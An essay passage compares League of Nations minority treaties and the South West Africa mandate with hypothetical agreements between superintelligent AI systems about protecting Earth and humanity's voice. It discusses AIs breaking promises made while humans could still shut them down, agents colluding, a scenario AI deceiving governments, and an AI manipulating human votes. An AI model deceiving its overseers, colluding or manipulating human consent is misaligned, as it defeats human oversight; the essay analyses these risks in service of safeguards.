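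The states that had made promises also resented the countries that had not. Mazower's earlier essay, *Minorities and the League of Nations in Interwar Europe* (1997), describes the treaties as "bitterly resented as a humiliation", above all because no universal system existed. President Woodrow Wilson had at first proposed a general clause on racial and religious toleration for the League's Covenant, but according to Fink, Britain feared complications for its empire and preferred to put minority clauses in treaties that transferred territory. The anthropologist Jane Cowan, in an Allegra Lab piece, notes that Britain escaped these obligations while struggling with Ireland.

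In 1922 the League's Assembly only expressed the hope that states not bound by the minority treaties would treat their minorities at least as well as the treaties required. When Haiti's delegate proposed a convention in 1933 to protect the rights of every inhabitant of every state, no action followed. Governments that opposed general rules argued that such rules would create an artificial problem in countries that had no minorities or had already settled relations between their peoples.

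The bound states also complained that separate schools kept minorities from assimilating, when older nations had become uniform by absorbing different peoples. They said that public criticism in Geneva fed hostile propaganda. In 1939 a Polish representative complained that countries with no obligations of their own were using the procedure to pressure countries that had them.

This resentment was dangerous because the system depended on the goodwill of the governments it supervised, as *The Genesis of Minority Rights in the League of Nations and Beyond* (Mandal, 2023) explains. Poland's refusal to cooperate in 1934 showed how easily a government could withdraw that goodwill. After the Second World War, the great powers accepted a doctrine of individual human rights that covered everybody, including their own citizens. Mazower argues that they liked it partly because it had no binding legal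 force and freed them from the specific commitments of the old system. The states bound by the old system got the equality they had asked for, but minorities lost the right to hold anybody to a particular promise through the League.

### Whether AI systems would keep their word

Neither A nor B would start with Poland's grievance, but an AI system might still keep its promises less reliably than a government. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans should not make deals with an AI that may become superintelligent.

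Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that humans could still shut down. It offers to devote a good part of the universe to human happiness if they let it grow. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this promise, partly because it probably won't value promises for their own sake. People benefit from a reputation for honesty, but evolution could not easily produce an instinct that checked each time whether anyone would find out, so it gave them a general distaste for cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI would happen to produce the same distaste. They note that even human cultures differ on whether promises to strangers count.

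Their other reason is that humans cannot punish the AI once it is superintelligent. Humans also cannot check beforehand whether it means what it says, because any tool it offers them for reading its mind might be a trick. Even if the young AI is sincere, its mature successor could disregard the promise, as most adults would disregard one they made at the age of four.

This is a strong argument against relying on a promise that A makes to humans. But the Earth clause is a promise to B, which can punish A and may be able to read A's design. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts this difference between promises to humans and promises to B. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics, because they can tell whether a car works, and cheats everybody else. In this comparison, humans are ordinary customers and B is a mechanic.

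MIRI, where both men work, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to study how such agents might cooperate. In the dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. If neither informs, each serves two years. Informing takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two years to the other's, so each serves less time by informing, whatever the other does. But if both inform, each serves three years instead of two.

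MIRI's researchers wrote programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code before choosing. One of them, FairBot, stays silent if it can prove that its opponent will stay silent, and otherwise informs. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code differs and is in different programming languages. The programs do this without a court or a second round in which to retaliate. Real AI systems would not run on formal proofs, but the result shows that agents who understand each other well enough can have a reason to be trustworthy.

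Whether this protects the Earth depends on what B checks. Other agents cooperate with FairBot because it refuses to cooperate with agents that cheat. Suppose B verifies that A will stay off B's asteroids, but would sign the agreement whether or not A meant to spare the Earth. A then has no reason to mean it. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about humans who would release an AI regardless of whether it would later help them. Their objection therefore does apply to a promise between AI systems if the promisee doesn't care enough about that promise to refuse to sign without it.

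B could make the clause more reliable by asking A for a single commitment to the whole agreement. A would then have to be the kind of system that keeps every term, so it couldn't keep the terms about asteroids and drop the one about the Earth. This would protect humans better, but A might object to tying valuable promises to one it considered minor.

B also has to check what A will become, because A could sign in good faith and then rewrite itself into something that no longer cares about the promise. A jointly built enforcer like Consensus-1 would reduce this problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares also think two superintelligences could build one. The Earth clause would then have a judge with more force than the promisor, as Lawrence did and the minorities did not. If the enforcer had orders to protect the Earth, humans would not need B to take their side each time.

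The enforcer would still be only as reliable as its builders made it. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the builders of Consensus-1 are not entirely sure that it will uphold even the part of the deal they care about most. A and B might test the Earth clause much less carefully than the parts that matter most to them.

### When a rival would look away

Without an enforcer of that kind, humans would depend on one AI system to object when the other broke its promise. That system might object because it cared about humans, as a kin state cares about its minority abroad, but without the territorial claims. It might also object because it saw the breach as a warning about its own safety. Either motive would have to outweigh the trouble of objecting.

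Suppose B starts mining in Siberia. A cares somewhat about humans, so stopping the mine is worth 2 units of resources to A. If A confronts B, it loses 3 units to reduced trade and extra defences, and has an 80% chance of stopping the mine. The expected benefit of 1.6 units is less than the loss, so A does nothing. Concern for humans would be enough on its own only if stopping the mine were worth more than 3.75 units to A.

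But A might also wonder whether B plans to seize some of A's asteroids. Suppose that before the breach A put the chance of this at 5%, and that confronting B now would save A 20 units if B had such a plan. That adds 1 unit to the expected benefit, bringing it to 2.6, which is still less than 3. If a system with such a plan would break the Earth clause half the time, and a system without one a tenth of the time, the mine raises the chance that B has a plan to about 21%. Confronting B is then worth about 5.8 units, so A does it.

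| What A believes about B after the breach | Expected benefit of a confrontation | Cost | A's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat to A's asteroids | 1.6 | 3 | Overlooks the mine |
| 5% chance of a threat, as before | 2.6 | 3 | Overlooks the mine |
| 21% chance of a threat | 5.8 | 3 | Confronts B |

B can prevent the confrontation by announcing the mine in advance and inviting A to inspect B's ships, factories and plans. If A finds no sign of a planned attack on its asteroids, its suspicion falls back to 5% or lower and it can ignore the mine. Good inspection would therefore make breaches of the Earth clause less alarming to A, even though it would also make them easier to detect. Governments that cannot see each other's plans have more reason to worry about how a neighbour treats the weak.

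A breach is also uninformative if everybody regards promises about humans as a special case. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about the Europeans who broke treaties with Native Americans, since any harm to their reputations was not enough to stop them. Players in a repeated game often cooperate because cheating now invites punishment later, but in the last round they no longer have that reason. The Europeans believed they were in the last round with peoples who could no longer retaliate, while they continued to deal with each other.

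B could also break the clause gradually. If stopping one small mine is worth only half a unit to A, no single mine justifies a 3-unit quarrel, even though ten together would. A could keep a running total and object once it was large enough, but eight mines would already exist by then.

Making it less risky to complain would help more. A and B could agree beforehand that for each unauthorised mine on Earth, the offender must give the other a fixed number of asteroids. A could then claim its asteroids without threatening a war, and would have a reason to complain even if it cared nothing for humans. It would also have a reason to invent breaches, so somebody would have to check the claims.

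The penalty for a breach must not be more damage to the Earth. Tit for Tat, a common strategy in repeated games, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If A copied B's mine in Siberia by opening one in Canada, humans would be worse off than if A had done nothing. The law of treaties addresses this danger. A state can usually suspend a treaty if another party seriously breaks it, but the Vienna Convention makes an exception for terms that protect people in humanitarian treaties. A and B would need a similar exception, so that either system could punish a breach only by taking something the other valued.

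All of this assumes that A and B stay roughly equal. If B expected to be much stronger than A within a year, it would be nearing the last round with A as well, and A's objections would no longer deter it.

### Where the comparison with minorities fails

The governments that signed minority treaties had reasons to keep them that A and B may not have. In the 1921 census, minorities made up almost a third of Poland's population. They farmed, paid taxes and served in the army, so a government that alienated them all would have had trouble running the country. Clemenceau told the Poles that these populations would accept their new position more easily if they knew from the start that they were protected. If humans produced nothing that A or B wanted and could not threaten either of them, A and B would gain nothing from their loyalty.

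Many minorities also had kin abroad. Humans might have no equivalent among AI systems, unless people have managed to build one. The Jews of eastern Europe are a closer match, because they had no kin state. They did have advocates in other countries, who helped to get Jewish rights into the Polish treaty. The description of Fink's book *Defending the Rights of Others* calls these advocates ardent but divided, and they had no government of their own to defend Jewish rights when Hungary and Romania turned against their Jews. Even so, Jews were part of the economy and society around them, and humans might not be as involved in the economy and society of A and B.

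Some of the differences favour humans. Governments broke their promises partly because they wanted a uniform nation, their voters wanted the minority's land and jobs, or they feared that a neighbour would use the minority to claim territory. A and B have no nation to unify and may have little use for farmland. They could therefore have weaker reasons than Poland both to keep the promise and to break it, so a small change in how much either system valued the Earth could decide whether the promise was kept.

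Kin states also gave minorities somewhere to go. In 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to exchange well over a million people, which Steiner thinks removed a serious source of danger between the two countries. The Germans whom Poland and Czechoslovakia expelled after 1945 lost nearly everything they owned, but most reached Germany alive. If A and B decided that humans were in the way, humans would have no kin state to take them in.

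## Who would speak for humanity, and what would strengthen its position

Suppose A and B have given humanity a veto over changes to the Earth clause, and A asks for permission to mine the Arctic. Someone would have to answer for humanity, but no government speaks for all humans. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states, and many of them never let their people choose who represents them.

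A worldwide vote would settle who answers, but people may not have a consistent answer to give. Suppose they can keep the clause unchanged, let A mine the Arctic in return for a yearly payment to everyone, or let A cool the planet with a sunshade. Three equal groups rank the options differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present clause | Mine | Sunshade |
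| 2 | Mine | Sunshade | Present clause |
| 3 | Sunshade | Present clause | Mine |

Two groups prefer the present clause to the mine, two prefer the mine to the sunshade, and two prefer the sunshade to the present clause. This kind of circle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, gives power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If A first asks people to choose between the clause and the sunshade, the sunshade wins. A then puts the mine against the sunshade and gets its mine, although two-thirds of humanity preferred the clause to the mine.

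A majority can also sell what belongs to other people. Suppose a mine in Siberia would cost 30 million Siberians $1 million each, or $30 trillion in total. If A offers $1,000 to each of 4.1 billion people elsewhere, they may well vote yes, and A will have bought humanity's consent for $4.1 trillion. Giving every region a veto would prevent this, but then one region could block a sunshade that all the others needed.

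### A test from the 2026 scenario

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, AI systems divide up space while humans are still powerful enough to send a negotiator. Elara-3 bargains for the United States and its nine closest allies. Those ten countries have about 820 million people, a tenth of humanity, and the quarter of space set aside for humans is meant entirely for them. China and the five countries named as hosts of Agent-4 have about 3.5 billion people, and their governments take advice from Deep-2 or Agent-4, which are on the other side of the negotiation.

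When Agent-4 was looking for governments to run it, it offered to represent everyone, telling leaders that it served all humans and all nations and that America wanted only client states. The leaders who believed this were wrong about Agent-4 but had some reason to fear America, since Elara-3 later helped overthrow several governments.

It is hard to name a body that would have done better. The White House knew the terms, but most of humanity had no vote in choosing it. Consulting the allies, as America had promised on such decisions, would have brought in only the same tenth of humanity. The UN General Assembly includes nearly every country, but in this story it would have been less independent than a narrower delegation, because many of its delegates would have arrived with instructions that Agent-4 or Deep-2 had helped to write.

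Many people in Brazil or India might have accepted the deal anyway, because the alternative was a possible war with biological weapons. They would have had a stronger objection to how the Americans used the human share. Elara-3 could have held that quarter of space for all humans without asking the other two systems for anything more.

### People who act for others in law

Courts regularly deal with people who have rights but cannot defend them. A grandmother who wants to leave money to a small child can give it to a trustee, who legally owns it but may use it only for the child's benefit. She chooses the trustee, but the trustee answers to the child, who can sue over losses and ask a court to appoint somebody else. However, a child may not know that the money exists or how well the trustee has invested it. English and American courts therefore usually let beneficiaries cancel a sale of trust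 property to the trustee himself, even if he paid a fair price.

AI systems A and B could make a third system, C, trustee of the Earth. Humans would then have an interest in the planet itself as well as in a promise about it. But if no court could remove C, C would effectively own the Earth.

If a child has to go to court, a judge can appoint a guardian for the lawsuit, who answers to the judge. A New York case shows how this can work for a large and divided group. A bank had pooled 113 small trusts and asked a judge to approve its accounts, which would prevent the beneficiaries from later challenging its management. The judge appointed one guardian, Kenneth Mullane, for absent people with a claim to the income, and another for those with a claim to the capital. Investments that suit one group can hurt the other.

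Mullane objected that the bank had notified the beneficiaries only through a newspaper. In 1950 the US Supreme Court held that the bank had to write to those whose addresses it knew. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "process which is a mere gesture is not due process". He did not insist on reaching every beneficiary, because if most of them heard of the case, a successful objection by any of them would help the rest.

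Humans could similarly have separate guardians for Siberians, uploads and people not yet born. But guardians and judges may have their own ideas of what is good for the people they protect. In 1968 the English Court of Appeal had to decide, on behalf of children and unborn descendants, whether to let a family move its trusts to Jersey, which would have saved a great deal of tax. Lord Denning refused, partly because of his own view, which may have been right, that growing up in England was worth more than money.

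If someone leaves money in a charitable trust to educate poor children, individual children may not have the right to sue when the trustees misuse it, so an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. The English attorney general is a member of the government. In most American states, voters elect the attorney general, who may care more about them than about the charity's beneficiaries.

In 2002 the trustees of a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, planned to sell the chocolate company they controlled. The sale would have diversified the school's investments, but the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt it because it might harm the town. Unlike the children, the town's residents could vote for him. An official whom A and B appointed to enforce the Earth clause would have a similar reason to put the wishes of A and B ahead of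 humanity's interests.

### The sacred trust in South West Africa

The League of Nations applied the idea of trusteeship to whole peoples. After the First World War, the victors took Germany's colonies but agreed to govern them as mandates instead of annexing them. Article 22 of the League's Covenant called the well-being and development of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia, in December 1920. It could govern the mandate as part of its own territory, but had to promote the inhabitants' well-being "to the utmost" and report to the League's Council every year.

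The inhabitants of the mandated territories had no say in this. President Wilson's draft of the Covenant would have let them appeal to the League against a breach, or ask for a different governing power. The South African general Jan Smuts had suggested a similar right in 1918, though for other territories. The final Covenant contained no such right, as the International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S. W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) recounts. From 1923 the inhabitants could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about.

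South Africa enforced racial separation in the territory. From 1946, it insisted that the mandate had lapsed with the League, according to Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023). The International Court of Justice disagreed in *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* (1950), advising by twelve votes to two that South Africa still had to send reports and petitions, now to the UN. The General Assembly later asked whether a UN committee could hear petitioners in person, which the League had never done, and the court said it could (International Court of Justice, 1956).

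This advice did not bind South Africa, which continued to refuse UN supervision. In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, two of the few African states that had belonged to the League, sued for a binding judgment. They argued that apartheid broke the promise to promote the inhabitants' well-being. In 1962 the Court voted eight to seven to hear the case. At the hearings, which ran from March to November 1965, South Africa called all fourteen witnesses, and only one, the editor of a Windhoek newspaper, was listed as working in the territory.

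In *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* (1966), the International Court of Justice rejected the claims without deciding whether South Africa had broken its promise. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to break the tie. Bishop's digest of the judgment lists the seven judges who had voted in 1962 against hearing the case. Six of them, including Spender, were among the seven who prevailed in 1966, so the result owed a good deal to changes among the other judges.

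The prevailing judges held that South Africa was an agent or trustee of the League and answered only to the League for how it treated the inhabitants. Individual members of the League were not parties to the mandate and had only the rights it "unequivocally conferred" on them. The mandate did give their missionaries the right to enter and live in the territory. On this reasoning, Liberia might have sued if South Africa had turned away a Liberian missionary, but it could not sue over apartheid.

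Since the League of Nations no longer existed, this might mean nobody could enforce the trust. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966), the judges replied that a court could not avoid that result by inventing a right. They contrasted the mandates with the minority treaties, which had expressly let Council members go to court to protect minorities. AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, complained that after so much effort and expense the Court had not reached the crucial questions.

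The UN General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over South West Africa in October 1966. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence there illegal and asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences followed. South Africa's representative told the judges that "no legal provision prevents its annexing South West Africa". The judges found by thirteen to two that South Africa had to leave, and by eleven to four that other states must not treat its rule there as lawful, according to the Court's summary of the opinion, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971).

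In 1966 the Court had looked to what the founders of the mandates intended around 1920. The 1971 judges also considered how the law had changed since then, and concluded that the trust's ultimate aim was independence. They held that such an institution "cannot be presumed to lapse before the achievement of its purpose". They rejected the argument that the League could have ended the mandate only with South Africa's cooperation, because ending an arrangement over one party's serious breach does not require that party's consent.

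The judges used the 1966 judgment against South Africa rather than overruling it. They reasoned that if only the League could hold South Africa to the trust, the UN had to have that power as the League's successor, because otherwise there would be no remedy. Gerald Fitzmaurice and André Gros, who had been on the winning side in 1966, dissented.

The judges had observed that calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it", and South Africa stayed in Namibia. Namibia became independent in March 1990, after a long war and a settlement that also provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola.

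The UN needed somebody to speak for Namibians, so in 1976 the General Assembly recognised SWAPO, the main liberation movement, as their "sole and authentic representative". When Namibians voted in 1989, SWAPO won clearly with 57%, but more than two-fifths of voters chose other parties.

### Six ways to strengthen the human position

A beneficiary's position can improve long before it becomes a party. The measures below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

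| Measure | What humans must do while they still have power | Latest useful time | What could hollow it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the terms | Build AI systems that disclose their agreements, and monitor how they communicate | Before signing | A decoy text, or terms that nobody can follow |
| A right to be heard | Set up a body that can gather and present human views | Before A and B settle the terms | No duty to wait or to reply |
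| Standing | Get a clear right to complain, and a way to choose who uses it, into the text | At signing | A representative whom A and B choose or pay |
| A veto over amendment | Agree on a voting rule and a secure way to vote | At signing | Bought votes, or amendments disguised as interpretation |
| An AI agent that is itself a party | Build a system that reliably serves humans, with enough computing power to matter | Before negotiations begin | An agent that serves only some humans, or misleads them |
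| Assets that A and B need | Keep physical control of them as well as ownership | Before A and B can seize or replace them | Sale, theft or a substitute |

Without notice of an agreement, humans may not know what power they have, even though notice itself gives them no power to change anything. In the 2026 scenario, the deal between the AI systems depended on governments, including China's, shutting down most of the world's AI chips. If Beijing had known that space was being divided, it could have asked for a share in return. Notice would also let people rely on a promise, and that reliance may make their right permanent.

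A right to be heard would do little for humans if the AI systems could amend their agreement within hours. Humans would also need a fixed waiting period before any amendment takes effect and a written answer to their objections. The UN committee's right to hear Namibian petitioners brought it information and publicity, but South Africa was under no pressure to listen.

The main lesson of the 1966 judgment on standing is that an agreement should include an explicit right to sue. One clear sentence in the mandate could have let Ethiopia and Liberia sue. The agreement should also provide for a successor if the complaints body disappears, and specify what happens if its judges are evenly divided.

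A veto needs a voting rule that protects people who stand to lose more than others. In the Siberian example, A and B could require a majority of Siberians as well as a majority of humanity. A would then have to pay about 15 million Siberians at least $1 million each, which raises the cost of consent from $4.1 trillion to about $19 trillion. The other 15 million Siberians could still lose their homes without compensation, so A would have to compensate everyone affected, however they voted.

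An AI agent negotiating for humanity could understand terms that no human delegate could, and could refuse to sign. It would also have to help design any successor to A and B, because otherwise the merger could leave it out. However, humans might be unable to check what it told them. They could build a second agent to examine the first, but the two might collude, and each would still need instructions from people who disagree. Even an honest agent might serve only some of those people, as Elara-3 did when it was honest with the White House but did nothing for Brazil.

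Assets can protect humans even without a court. Salib and Goldstein explain that a pact between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would not be credible, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps no victim to bring it. Trade can deter an attack where such a pact cannot, but if humans have only resources to sell, trade protects them only until the AI systems have bought those resources.

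Humans would therefore do better to rent out chip factories or power stations than to sell them, and to keep the ability to shut them down. If A attacked humans, it would then lose its supply of chips or power. This stops deterring A once it can build its own factory faster than humans can shut theirs down. The strongest measure on the list may thus be the first to stop working, so humans should use it early to obtain the others.

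### A veto that A and B could ignore

A sceptic could say that a veto adds nothing if A and B can mine the Arctic anyway. South Africa stayed in Namibia for almost nineteen years after the 1971 opinion, though nearly every government considered its presence illegal.

A human veto over changes to the Earth clause lets rival AI systems see a breach. Without the veto, system A can offer system B something in return for its consent, and the two can change the clause lawfully. A third system, C, learns only that A and B amend their agreement when they both want to. With the veto, A and B must break a promise to make the same change without human consent. If C has its own treaty with A, including terms that A may not change without C's consent, the breach shows C how A treats such terms.

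Suppose the mine is worth 5 units to A, but ignoring a human refusal would make C distrust A, leaving A 3 units worse off. A would still gain 2 units by ignoring the refusal, so the sceptic is right that humans cannot stop the mine. But A would gain 4 units by giving humans 1 unit in exchange for their consent, and it would give them up to 3. The veto can therefore be worth something to humans even if A would certainly override it without a deal. It is worth nothing if no C exists, or if C thinks promises about humans are a special case.

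A would also have a reason to manipulate humans into consenting. In 1971 South Africa claimed that the territory's people wanted its rule and proposed a plebiscite there, to be supervised jointly by the Court and the South African government. The Court declined because it had already decided that the mandate was over. C would need some way to tell a free vote from one that A had arranged, which may be harder than detecting a mine.

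### Whether a well-meaning party would do better

Perhaps humans should stay out of the negotiation. If B wants them to flourish, it can bargain at A's speed and conceal how much it would give up for them. A delegation from 193 governments would probably leak the least it would accept. A could also offer some of those governments Mars in return for abandoning the others.

In a related debate about how to build AI, some people argue that one well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting systems, which can deadlock, collude or race each other to the bottom. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) reply in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this compares an ideal single system with a poorly understood group. They add that if the single system's values are slightly wrong, nobody else is there to correct it.

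They also doubt that predicting what people want can replace asking them. Open procedures let people contribute information that only they have, and require decision-makers to give reasons. People disagree about values, and a system with one objective has to favour some of those values over others. It may also change what people want while trying to satisfy them. An AI that spoke for humanity for years could end up representing people who agreed with it because it had persuaded them.

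These are good reasons for humans to want a voice, but A may not find them persuasive. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement works only while the people in it keep accepting it. But if A and B need nothing from humans, their agreement can work without human acceptance.

It is also hard to tell a well-meaning guardian from one that merely claims to be. South Africa told the International Court of Justice that its rule benefited the inhabitants, and argued that it had broken no promise unless its policies had some other purpose. The Court held that South Africa's motives were irrelevant, because the laws themselves denied people basic rights on grounds of race. A similar rule for the Earth clause would let humans complain about what B had done without proving that B had stopped caring about them.

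The case for trusting B is strongest where nearly all humans want the same thing. Almost everyone wants to survive and keep the sunlight, and B hardly needs a human delegation to know that. The case is much weaker where B has to choose between people, as Elara-3 did when it held a quarter of space for a tenth of them. Elara-3 could have negotiated alone in December 2027, secured that quarter for humanity as a whole, and left humans to argue about the shares over the following decades, since nobody in the story was yet ready to settle the stars.
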